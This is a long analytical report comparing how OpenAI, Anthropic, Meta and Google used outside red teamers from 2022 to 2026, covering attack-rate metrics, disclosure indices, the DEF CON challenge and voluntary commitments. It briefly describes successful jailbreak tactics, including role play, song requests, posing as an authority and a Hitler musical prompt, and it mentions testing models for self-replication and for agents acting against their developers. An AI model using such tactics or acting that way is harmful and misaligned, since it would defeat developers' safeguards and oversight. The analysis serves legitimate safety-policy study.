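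Gamma could fall without the model becoming safer in general. Meta trained the model on the testers' attacks, so it may have become good at resisting these particular people and their favourite methods. Memorising the exact prompts would not have been enough to lower gamma, because gamma counts new ones. But a tester who relies on requests for songs will have less success once the model has learned to resist them, even if someone new could still succeed within minutes using a different method.

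Gamma also depends on the testers' skill and persistence. If the most inventive testers left after the first round, or everyone was tired by the fifth, gamma would fall even if the model hadn't changed. A better comparison would have a new group attack the old and new versions without knowing which was which, as in Anthropic's crowdworker study. The paper's red-teaming section does not mention such a comparison or say who took part in each round.

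Gamma also does not account for severity, so a mildly irresponsible piece of financial advice and a usable plan for an attack each add one to the total. The testers' five-point ratings could have distinguished them, but the section gives gamma only as a single figure, and only for the 7B model, the smallest of the three sizes Meta released.

Meta also found that, on average, 90% of the prompts that succeeded in one round failed against the next version of the model. In the example above, about 130 of the 144 prompts would stop working. Training on the test could inflate the 90% figure even more, because that figure measures resistance to attacks that Meta already had and could use in training.

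### The 34B model that Meta held back

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, but did not release the 34B version in July. Touvron and colleagues explain in a footnote that they were delaying it because they had not had time "to sufficiently red team" it. Meta held the model back even though training it had used almost a third of the computing time spent on the four base models.

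Meta had already run a large safety evaluation on the 34B chat model, using about 2,000 hostile prompts and having three people judge each answer. The model broke Meta's safety standards in 4.45% of its answers, compared with 3.88% for Falcon. The comparison is hard to interpret because Falcon's answers were often only a sentence or two long, and Meta warned that its standards probably favoured its own models. Meta still did not consider the 34B model ready despite its respectable score, which suggests that the company valued red teaming as more than a supplement to evaluations.

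Red teaming could therefore affect the timing of a release at Meta, as it could at Google, which delayed Gemini Ultra partly to complete outside red teaming. But Meta didn't explain in the footnote how much red teaming would have been enough, or whether the outside testers or its own staff had run out of time. Meta released the larger and more capable 70B model on schedule. It presumably thought the testers had had enough time with that model, but it published no standard that others could use to check.

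### What the testing could not cover

Meta released the weights of the three base models and the three chat models together. The red teaming described in its announcement covered only the chat models.

On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about different groups, the 70B base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the chat model 0.01%. Meta had filtered the training data only lightly, partly so that others could adapt the base models for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Touvron and colleagues warn that people who use the base models "need to be particularly cautious" and should add their own safeguards.

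That advice is useful to a responsible company, but it has no effect on someone who wants a model without safeguards. Such a person doesn't need the base model, since anyone with the chat model's weights can train its safeguards away. Meta's licence prohibits harmful uses, but Meta can't see what people do with Llama 2 on their own computers.

The most important results for an open release are therefore those about what a model can do, because they still apply after someone removes the refusals. Meta's short statement about weapons is frustratingly unclear on this point. If "marginal" means that Llama 2 contained little information that would help someone make weapons, the finding is reassuring about the base models too. But if the models did contain useful information and "mitigated" means that Meta trained the chat version not to reveal it, that protection is lost once someone removes the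 safeguards.

The first reading is plausible. Llama 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4, scoring 68.9% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%, and 29.9% on a programming test, compared with 67%. GPT-4's testers had found many of its answers about weapons vague or wrong. But readers have to infer this from general scores, and Meta could have settled the question with a few more sentences.

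A week after the release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this loss of control with the same subcommittee whose leaders had written to Meta. He said that once a developer has released a model in an uncontrolled way, "it's entirely out of your hands." He wanted advocates of open release to find ways to make safeguards harder to remove. Amodei had a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic competes with Meta and does not publish its models' weights. But he conceded that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and said he worried mainly about more capable ones to come.

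In the record of that session, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Blumenthal also acknowledged that Meta had documented its safety work better for Llama 2 than for LLaMA. But he suspected that business decisions were driving the company's agenda.

### Open release as a form of testing

Meta replied to such criticism that openness makes models safer. It argued in its announcement that when developers and researchers everywhere can "stress test" a model, they will find and solve problems quickly as a community, and Meta can learn from them. On this view, the release itself was a much larger test than the one involving the 350 testers.

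This argument has merit because people who download the weights can study and retrain the model for as long as they like, without an invitation from Meta, and can publish what they find. Few outside testers of GPT-4 or Gemini had even two of these freedoms. The senators also accepted part of the argument. They wrote in their letter that access to a full model allows kinds of research and testing that are harder with closed systems such as GPT-4 or Bard.

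Outsiders tested Llama 2 after its release. Hackers attacked it at the DEF CON conference in August 2023, for instance, and participants in another exercise examined how well it resisted requests for scientific disinformation. *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, the Royal Society's summary of that exercise, quotes prompts and answers word for word. Google has published nothing comparable from the outside groups that tested Gemini Ultra.

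The argument is weaker for fixing faults. Meta planned to publish improved versions of the chat models, and a careful company would probably switch to them, but someone who benefits from a fault would keep the old copy. Open-source software has a similar problem, but a program's faults usually endanger its own users, which gives them a reason to update, whereas the person who refuses to update a language model may be the one causing the harm.

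Large numbers of testers are also less reassuring than they sound, because nobody who downloads the model has to report what they find. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA. If that many people each attacked the 7B version of Llama 2 for one hour at the final gamma of 0.45, they would find about 45,000 successful prompts, many of them probably similar. Those prompts would be valuable evidence if Meta received them, but any that went unreported would keep working against the copies already in circulation.

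Open release is therefore most useful for testing the next model. It may do this better than any private testing a company could organise, because Meta can study a year of attacks on one model before it releases another. It can't replace testing before release, since the first people to discover a serious fault may be those who want to exploit it. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the model is. For a model like Llama 2, if the information it could give about weapons really was marginal, the research benefits could easily outweigh the harm from faults that nobody can repair. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the harm from a single missed fault might outweigh those benefits.

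Meta also expected the companies that built on Llama 2 to do some of the testing. Touvron and colleagues told developers to run safety tests suited to their applications before launching them, and Meta supplied a guide and sample code. This is sensible up to a point, because a medical chatbot and a video game character need different tests. At the Senate hearing, however, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared open release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with advice on the packet about how much to keep in one place. He thought the seller should still bear some liability if a customer made a bomb.

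In December 2023, Meta started the Purple Llama project to develop safety tools in the open. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and many other partners, some of which had also supported the launch of Llama 2. Meta continued to test models before release, and for Llama 3.1 in 2024 it again reported red teaming by external and internal experts.

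## The four developers measured on the same questions

Outsiders tested GPT-4, Claude, Llama 2 and Gemini Ultra between August 2022 and February 2024, close enough in time that a side-by-side comparison is reasonable. In the table, "not disclosed" means neither the developer nor the testers appear to have published the information. The Claude column covers ARC's test and the biosecurity project, but not Anthropic's crowdworker study, which used earlier models.

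| | GPT-4 | Claude (early 2023) | Llama 2 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tested?** | More than 50 experts chosen by OpenAI, most of those interviewed paid about $100 an hour; ARC | ARC; biosecurity experts (names, number and pay not disclosed) | More than 350 employees, contract workers and vendors' staff (number of outsiders and pay not disclosed) | "A small set" of outside groups chosen by Google (names, number and pay not disclosed) |
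| **Which version, with what access?** | Several versions, from one with few safeguards to later ones with more; no fine-tuning for ARC | Biosecurity: a model without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools; versions not disclosed; ARC's access not disclosed | Successive versions of the chat models | One December 2023 checkpoint, by API or chat window, mostly with filters on; no fine-tuning |
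| **When?** | From August 2022 until shortly before release in March 2023 | ARC: first half of 2023, exact dates not disclosed; biosecurity: over six months, probably in part after Claude's launch | Several months before release in July 2023; exact dates not disclosed | "A number of weeks" around the turn of the year, before release in February 2024; end date not disclosed |
| **Who designed the tests and wrote the report?** | OpenAI set the areas and experts wrote prompts; ARC designed its own test; OpenAI wrote the public account | ARC designed its own test; design of the biosecurity tests not disclosed; Anthropic wrote the public account | Meta set the risk categories and testers wrote the conversations; Meta wrote the public account | The groups designed their own tests and wrote private reports; Google wrote the public account |
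| **What was published, and what changed?** | Findings by field; OpenAI retrained the model; effect on release date not disclosed | ARC's pre-release results not disclosed; general biosecurity findings; Anthropic changed its training and added filters | Attack success rate for the smallest model and a short statement on weapons; Meta retrained the models and delayed the 34B version | Outside groups' results not disclosed; effect on the model or release date not disclosed |

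The headcounts are hard to compare because each company counted something different. OpenAI counted experts, Meta counted everyone who took part, including its own staff, and Google referred to groups without giving their sizes. Meta may have used fewer independent specialists than OpenAI, even though its count of 350 is seven times OpenAI's 50. Hours would be a better measure, but figures exist only for GPT-4's experts and the biosecurity project. Meta must have recorded its testers' hours to calculate gamma, but it reported only the resulting rate.

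OpenAI named its experts, but Google did not name any of the groups that tested Ultra. ARC is the only outside tester in the table known to have worked for two of the developers.

The outside groups that tested Google's models seem to have had the most control over their tests, but the public has learned the least about what they found. Meta's testers worked within categories Meta had chosen, and their work produced the only figure that tracks a model's progress from round to round. A company may find it easier to publish a number it defined itself than an outsider's judgements. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and ARC's test of GPT-4 is an exception, because ARC designed the test and OpenAI published the main result.

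The experts who tested GPT-4 and Meta's testers also saw later versions of the models, but Google's groups apparently did not. None of the four companies published a result that would have stopped a release.

### What outside raters found

Researchers have scored these companies at least three times, though never on external testing alone.

In October 2023, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the government asked about, including securing model weights, monitoring misuse, and model evaluations and red teaming. On 27 October, the day the policies came out, the government also published 42 practices it thought such companies should follow.

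The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, published a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. Fifteen researchers compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices. They gave 2 points if a policy met a practice, 1 if it might and 0 if it did not, and at least two people checked each score. Anthropic earned 82% of the 84 possible points, Google DeepMind 75%, OpenAI 74% and Meta 48%. The gap between Google and OpenAI is about one point, the same as changing one score from "maybe" to "meets".

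This ranking is a poor guide to external testing, because the reviewers traced the main gains and losses to other subjects. Anthropic did well partly because it alone had published a policy for managing risk as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google lost points mainly because their own policies were unfinished. Meta lost points mainly on securing weights and preventing misuse, where a company that releases its weights is unlikely to score well. The reviewers did find that none of the six companies followed the practice of inviting outsiders to assess the data they put into their models.

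In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, from the research institute MIRI, Nate Soares and Matthew Gray assessed the same policies differently. They put Anthropic and OpenAI close together at the top, Google DeepMind well behind them and Meta last. Soares, who argues there for an indefinite pause in progress towards smarter-than-human AI, considered every policy inadequate. Gray found little in the policies to evaluate. One company offered at most $15,000 to people who reported flaws and another at most $20,000, but he couldn't tell whether a company that gave no figure paid more or less. He thought a meaningful evaluation would have to examine the companies' track records.

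*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, came out the same month and measured how much ten developers disclosed about their main models. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators and information the companies had made public by 15 September. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and the companies then had two weeks to dispute the scores. Meta scored 54, OpenAI 48, Google 40 and Anthropic 36, the reverse of the Leverhulme order. The two results are compatible, because Meta earned many of its points by publishing Llama 2's weights and details of how it built the model, while the Leverhulme reviewers marked it down for publishing the weights.

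Four of the indicators cover evaluation by third parties, which the researchers define as "significantly or fully independent" of the developer. Gemini was released too late for this edition, so the researchers assessed PaLM 2 for Google.

| Third-party evaluation of | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Limitations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
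| Risks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mitigations (safeguards) | No | No | No | No |

The row on risks is the most relevant, with a "yes" for OpenAI and Anthropic and a "no" for Meta and Google. Llama 2's "no" makes sense despite the 350 testers, because contract workers who follow Meta's instructions are hardly independent of it. However, a "yes" doesn't show that the evaluation came before release. Stanford's HELM project, for example, often compares models that are already on sale.

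The row on limitations probably shows only that outsiders could use the model. Nine of the ten developers earned that point, all but Inflection, whose model outsiders could not yet use. No developer earned the point for mitigations, which required only that outsiders be able to assess a model's safeguards, whether or not anyone had done so.

The Index also has an indicator for whether a company discloses how it decides to release a model. Only Hugging Face, which hosts open models, earned the point. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all scored zero, so the missing release thresholds in the comparison above are part of a broader lack of disclosure. Anthropic published its scaling policy after the cut-off date, so the policy did not count.

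### The study of the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues published the most direct rating of red teaming in August 2025, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on eight commitments that seven of them had first made in July 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each company separately, agreed 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

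Red teaming had three indicators: whether the company did it internally, whether it used outsiders, and whether the work covered all the risks named in the commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100%, Google and Meta scored 67%, and the average for all 16 companies was 35%. All four developers earned the point for using outsiders and differed only in their coverage of risks. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Google had red-teamed the effects of letting a model use tools and interact with other systems. They found no evidence that Meta had red-teamed either those effects or self-replication.

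The scorers may have been more lenient with Anthropic. Their short justification for giving it the point on coverage mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-replication or tool use. ARC did test Claude for self-replication, so Anthropic may well have deserved the point. Still, the gap between 67% and 100% comes from a single yes-or-no judgement, and slightly stricter or looser scoring could have closed it.

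The score for external red teaming is also too coarse to compare the exercises of 2023. A company could earn the point with either a long programme of expert testing or a much lighter arrangement, and the evidence extends to 17 months after the original promises. The evidence for OpenAI was the launch of its Red Teaming Network. The evidence for Anthropic, Google and Meta included a public hacking event where people attacked models that were mostly already on the market.

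The study is not fully independent of the Transparency Index either. Bommasani and Klyman worked on both, and Wang and colleagues based their method on the Index's. If the Index's method gives more credit for well-written documentation than for good testing, both sets of scores are probably skewed in the same way.

### The same attackers at DEF CON

The Generative Red Team Challenge, a public event at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, gave the same participants access to models from all four developers. The other models came from Cohere, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

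OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, an average of seven to eight per person. The event had about seven times as many participants as Anthropic's crowdworker study, but fewer than half as many conversations.

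Participants chose from challenges on 21 topics, submitted the answers they considered harmful or wrong, and earned points on a leaderboard. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes some of the successes. A student asked a model to play an actor in a musical about Hitler and got a song praising the Holocaust. A security consultant got what looked like Visa card numbers by asking for 16-digit numbers beginning with particular digits.

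The conversations in the event's dataset don't name the developer, so they can't be used to compare the four companies, even though differences between groups of testers would matter much less in such a comparison. The organisers also hid which model was which from the participants. The companies' agreements with the organisers put some questions off limits, and CyberScoop expected these to include how the companies' models compared. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village that hosted the event, said the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

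Even if the companies had been named, the results would not have reliably shown whose products were safer. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with additional layers of protection. If participants broke one company's model more often, its product might have been less safe, or the company might have sent a model without its usual filters. Participants also chose their own challenges, so one model could have faced more of the easy ones.

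The judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure. In one challenge, participants had to make a model describe one group of people as less valuable than another. When someone got a model to rate doctors above other professions, some judges thought it had described only a job's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, thought the answer ranked people, partly because not everyone has the same chance of becoming a doctor.

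*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the 2023 event's search for one-off prompts with the following year's attempt to simulate a realistic evaluation. Such a search produces examples of what can go wrong, but to estimate how often each model fails, the organisers would have had to give every model the same attacks.

The event was better at finding weaknesses that the models shared. Asking for role play or a story often worked, as it had on early versions of Llama 2, and so did claiming to be an authority on the subject. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student who finished in the top ten, found that models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English.

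CyberScoop describes the models as already on the market, so this was not a check before release. Some companies may have supplied unreleased research versions, but no launch is known to have depended on the results. Mislove, a White House science official at the time, wrote that the organisers would give the companies the data to help them improve their models. Employees of two of the companies, Google and Cohere, helped to write the organisers' report. Its authors say they did the analysis independently.

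### Did the companies act differently or disclose differently?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from what the companies chose to publish. They may have tested their models in similar ways but disclosed different amounts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects their scores. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without leaving any public evidence.

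Later editions of the Transparency Index suggest that the problem is serious. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked 19 developers to report on the indicators themselves, and 14 did. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in seven months. The new method and the different set of companies may explain some of the increase, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that companies disclosed new information. Much of it probably concerned things they were already doing.

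Unequal disclosure can also make the more open company look worse. Critics can point to the limitations of ARC's test of GPT-4 because OpenAI explained them. ARC's test of Claude may have had the same limitations, but Anthropic published too little about it for anyone to tell.

A company's silence about a test is still weak evidence that it did not run one, because companies like to publicise tests that make them look careful. But a company may also stay silent because the findings are dangerous or because it has signed a confidentiality agreement.

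For these reasons, the public record can't show that OpenAI tested GPT-4 more thoroughly than Anthropic tested Claude. Anthropic may have learned a lot from the safety researchers who had early access, and METR describes its work for the two companies in similar terms. The record also can't show whether Meta or Google used more independent experts, because neither said how many it used.

A difference is more secure if it rests on a public event or on a company's own description of what it did. Several pass that test:

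- **Form of release.** Meta published Llama 2's weights, and the other three companies kept theirs. Anyone can verify this.
- **Length of testing.** OpenAI allowed about seven months for testing GPT-4, and some of the experts confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they had worked over several months. Google's groups had less than three months with their checkpoint before Ultra came out. Google would have to have given outsiders a much earlier version, and never mentioned it, for the gap to disappear.
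- **Starting date.** OpenAI was using outside red teamers by 2022, while Google's own representatives described the red teaming of Bard in 2023 as internal. Google's later start is therefore more than a gap in the record, at least for red teaming of its main chatbot.
- **Control over the tests.** By the companies' own accounts, outsiders had more say over the tests of Ultra than over those of Llama 2. This difference is less certain than the others, because no named group has confirmed Google's account, and Meta doesn't identify who ran its separate tests on weapons.

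The objection does not apply to differences in publication, because what the developers disclosed is the conduct being compared. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI and Anthropic with reporting the results of adversarial testing, but not Google or Meta, which had described their methods without the results. They based their assessment of Google on the Gemini report itself, but their assessment of Meta on a later model, Llama 3.3, and Meta had published more about Llama 2.

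## Why practice differed between developers

None of the four companies seems to have publicly explained why it used outside testers differently from its competitors. Readers can find reasons for some decisions in company documents and employees' statements, but have to infer the rest from the dates and subjects of the tests and the choice of testers.

OpenAI had outside red teamers by 2022, while Google relied on its own staff until late 2023. ARC tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic but is not known to have tested any for Google or Meta before 2024. Meta used a large, mixed group of testers, whereas OpenAI picked specialists. Outside testers had months with GPT-4 but only weeks with Gemini Ultra.

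Six explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. For example, a company might bring in a biologist because it fears biological weapons, choose one its researchers already know, and cut her work short because a competitor is about to launch.

### The form of release

A company can fix a hosted model after launch, but it can't recall published weights. If this difference were the main reason practice varied, Meta would have tested most thoroughly before release, Google would have seen little need for external testers while LaMDA and PaLM stayed inside the company, and companies with hosted chatbots would have tested them in similar ways.

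Google's early conduct fits this explanation. So does OpenAI's, since it first used outside red teamers on an image generator it was about to open to the public. Meta's decision to hold back the 34B version of Llama 2, which it attributed to unfinished red teaming, fits too.

But Meta had also published weights for OPT and Galactica in 2022, and it described only standard safety tests for them. GPT-4 and Bard were both released as hosted products, a week apart in March 2023, but only GPT-4 had a documented outside red team. The form of release therefore can't explain the difference between OpenAI and Google.

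This explanation is also too flexible. Publishing weights is a reason to test more beforehand, but Meta's argument that everyone can test an open model afterwards could equally be a reason to test less. Because the explanation fits either outcome, the amount of testing Meta did is only weak evidence for it.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, and METR reviewed its methodology for them. OpenAI had also used outside evaluators for models whose weights it kept private, so the form of release did not determine whether it used them.

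### Confidence in internal review

Google had ethicists, a red team and tens of thousands of employees who could try a chatbot before the public did. A manager with those resources might reasonably think outsiders would add little except the risk of a leak. If this explanation is right, the largest companies would turn to outsiders last and treat them as a supplement to internal testing.

This explanation fits Google fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic were far smaller and were less likely to employ a nuclear specialist or a lawyer from Nairobi. It fits Meta less well, because Meta had its own red team and still commissioned third parties to attack Llama 2.

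The idea that Google felt no need for outsiders is an inference from what it did. Its managers do not appear to have said so, and its LaMDA researchers had written in favour of working with trusted partners. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) gives the inference some support. It describes executives assessing test results, safeguards and risks before deciding whether to launch. It also says that outside experts "augment" Google's own research and that teams "can also leverage" trusted testers from outside. As worded, the report makes executive review part of every launch but leaves the use of trusted testers to each team.

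However, a large review staff doesn't explain why Google changed its practice. Google more than doubled its number of internal reviews in 2023, the same year it brought in outside groups for Gemini. Senior leaders also didn't show confidence in internal review when they launched Bard against the judgement of some of their reviewers.

### What Google's own researchers recommended

In May 2023, two months after Bard's launch, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommended that developers use outside evaluators. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind and none worked at Meta. The others included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Paul Christiano of ARC and two people from OpenAI.

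The paper deals with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The authors want developers to find out whether a model can cause such harm and whether it tends to do so. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, help with weapons and "self-proliferation", meaning a model spreading copies of itself. They say a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals of its own.

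They propose three sources of evidence:

- **Internal evaluation.** The authors think nothing can replace this, because a developer's staff know how the model was designed and have deeper access than an API allows.
- **Access for outside researchers.** These researchers may explore the model freely or test for particular properties.
- **External audit.** An independent auditor evaluates the model in order to give a judgement, or contribute to one, on whether it is safe to release.

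Shevlane and colleagues also suggest that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release, including the time outsiders get. In a mature system, they write, a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before starting a risky training run.

Google announced PaLM 2 that same month, and there is no clear evidence that outsiders had red-teamed it. One reason for the mismatch is probably that DeepMind had not built LaMDA, PaLM or Bard. It merged with Google Brain only that April, and the merged laboratory later built Gemini.

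The paper's scope may be another reason. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately leave out the risk that a model performs an important task incompetently. Bard's dangerous advice on landing a plane is an example of that risk. Someone could consistently want outside audits of a model that might help build a weapon but not of a chatbot that is merely unreliable. The paper also describes the supply of auditors as "under-developed", so Google might have struggled to find suitable ones in early 2023.

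It is also possible that the researchers wanted outside testing for Bard and PaLM 2 but had no power to require it. A research paper doesn't bind its authors' employer. There seems to be no public account of what the researchers advised internally.

### Concern about dangerous capabilities

A company that worries about weapons, hacking or models that copy themselves needs rare expertise, which it may have to find outside its own staff. It would probably focus its outside testers on those subjects and on its most capable models.

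Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly directed outside testing at the risks or models that concerned them, and they gave that concern as a reason. Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts. OpenAI recruited specialists in weapons risks and cybersecurity, and asked ARC to test whether its model could replicate itself. Google's documented outside testing was on Gemini Ultra, its most capable model.

Meta wrote one short statement about its weapons tests, and its later safety policy covers fewer dangers than those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Meta's covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. The other three also cover AI that speeds up AI research, and Google's adds harmful manipulation and misalignment. A company that does not list loss of control among its risks has less reason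 to hire people who test for it. However, the 2025 comparison may not reflect what Meta's leaders thought in 2023. Llama 2 was also weaker than GPT-4, which gave Meta a fair reason to worry less.

This explanation doesn't cover how OpenAI started using outside testers. The outside testers of DALL-E 2 worked on harassment, bias and trademarks, and those of GPT-4 included specialists in law and education. OpenAI seems to have wanted many kinds of expert knowledge, including knowledge about catastrophic risks.

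The need for a biologist also doesn't explain why the biologist should be an outsider, since a company as rich as Google or Meta could hire one. Cost may be part of the reason, because a few weeks of an expert's time costs less than a permanent job. People outside the company may also find an outsider's judgement easier to believe.

### Ties between the evaluators and the laboratories

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he led ARC, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. If companies gave early access to people they already knew and trusted, one would expect ARC to test for those two companies first.

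OpenAI and Anthropic may have chosen ARC because they knew its staff or because it had the skills they wanted. Few people in 2022 had studied whether a language model could copy itself, and many of them may well have worked at an AI laboratory, so both reasons would have led to the same choice. No participant appears to have said that personal ties decided the choice.

METR, formerly ARC's evaluation team, has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some laboratory staff are also based (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if held to the legal standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at the company.

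These are good reasons to doubt METR's independence, but they do less to explain who got access. Most of the 50 experts who tested GPT-4 seem to have come from other circles, including an English teacher at a community college, so ties to ARC can't explain why OpenAI recruited them. By 2026, METR was also working with Google and Meta.

### Competition

A competitor might launch during any week that outsiders spend testing a finished model. Competition should therefore shorten testing most at companies that are behind and least at companies with no close rival.

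Of the six explanations, competitive pressure has the most direct testimony. Google employees told Bloomberg that the company's leaders accepted more risk after the "code red". Trusted testers then had about six weeks with Bard, while OpenAI, which was ahead, spent about seven months on GPT-4.

Google's plan for Ultra also left little room for delay. Shevlane and colleagues had advised developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about release dates. In December 2023, while outside groups were still testing Ultra, Google announced that it would release the model early the next year. That wording allowed a delay of a few weeks, but Google would have had to break a public promise if the testers had found a serious problem.

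Competition doesn't explain why Google initially relied on its own staff. Google tested LaMDA internally for a year when it was in no hurry to release the model, and outsiders did not red-team it then either. Meta's delay of the 34B model shows that a company could also hold back part of a release while competing, although Meta had three other sizes ready to publish.

### Government pressure and the July 2023 commitments

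On 21 July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the first of eight commitments, the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". They undertake to develop a detailed procedure for this, "drawing on independent domain experts, for all major public releases of new models" within the document's scope. They also promise to give significant attention to five subjects:

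- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- hacking abilities
- the effects of letting a model use tools and interact with other systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the document gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of models already released. The think tank CNAS (2023) highlighted this limit within days. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* also points out that the companies did not say how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would get to test the version about to be released or only an earlier one.

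Most of the testing described so far began too early for the commitments to have caused it. OpenAI started recruiting GPT-4's testers eleven months before the commitments were announced. Anthropic's crowdworker study came out in 2022, and ARC tested Claude in the first half of 2023. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, three days before the announcement, after several months of red teaming. Talks with the White House may have begun earlier, and Meta may have had the coming commitments in mind when it wrote up its tests, but the commitments did not yet exist when the red teaming began, so they can't have prompted it. They probably wouldn't have covered Llama 2 anyway, since it was weaker than GPT-4.

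Gemini is the exception. Google cited the commitments in its first report on the model, and later wrote that it had drawn the topics for outside testing partly from them. Google built Ultra, unlike Pro, to compete with the best models available, so Ultra was the one model the commitments clearly covered. Google may have applied them only to Ultra for that reason, though it has not said so.

### What the companies did from 2024 to 2026

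Google kept using outside groups after Gemini 1.0 and improved some of their terms. Groups from universities, civil society and business tested a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks, again without access to its weights. They chose their own methods and could turn the safety filters down or off. Some worked on it full time and others for one to three days a week. Google said it paid them and reported some of their results. It had not said whether it paid Ultra's testers.

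Google's record was worse a year later, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with promises the company had made to governments, including at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release, including internally. The first card came out weeks after the model and did not mention external testing. By Google's own account, Britain's AI Security Institute got the model only after its release. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, quotes the relevant Seoul commitment, under which developers "should also consider" results from outside evaluations, wording that leaves a company a lot of freedom.

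Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, told Fortune that the episode was part of a "race to the bottom". He suggested that Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or that it might have finished but now withheld results until a model was available to all its users, since it was still calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview". Either way, Google did not publish on time despite its promise to governments. By the end of 2025, Google was naming some of its outside testers, including Apollo Research for Gemini 3.

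OpenAI was under similar pressure that spring. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release, which is more access than Gemini Ultra's testers had. But according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR considered its evaluation of o3 rushed compared with earlier ones and thought more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

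OpenAI says outside teams used their own methods to test GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. Most of these subjects are on the list of dangerous capabilities in the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The subjects tested for GPT-5 are much narrower than GPT-4's 13 fields.

Anthropic increasingly asked outsiders to check its reasoning as well as its models. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report's argument about the danger of models automating AI research. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

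There is less evidence about Meta. It took part in the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. Whether a company later publishes a model's weights makes little difference to that risk, so Meta's participation is not surprising. Meta's hosted models would be the best test of the first explanation. If the form of release matters most, external testing of those models should resemble that of OpenAI's models and differ from that of Meta's open models.

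### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on other companies to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 29 September, technology executives and President Trump agreed to a voluntary accord that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

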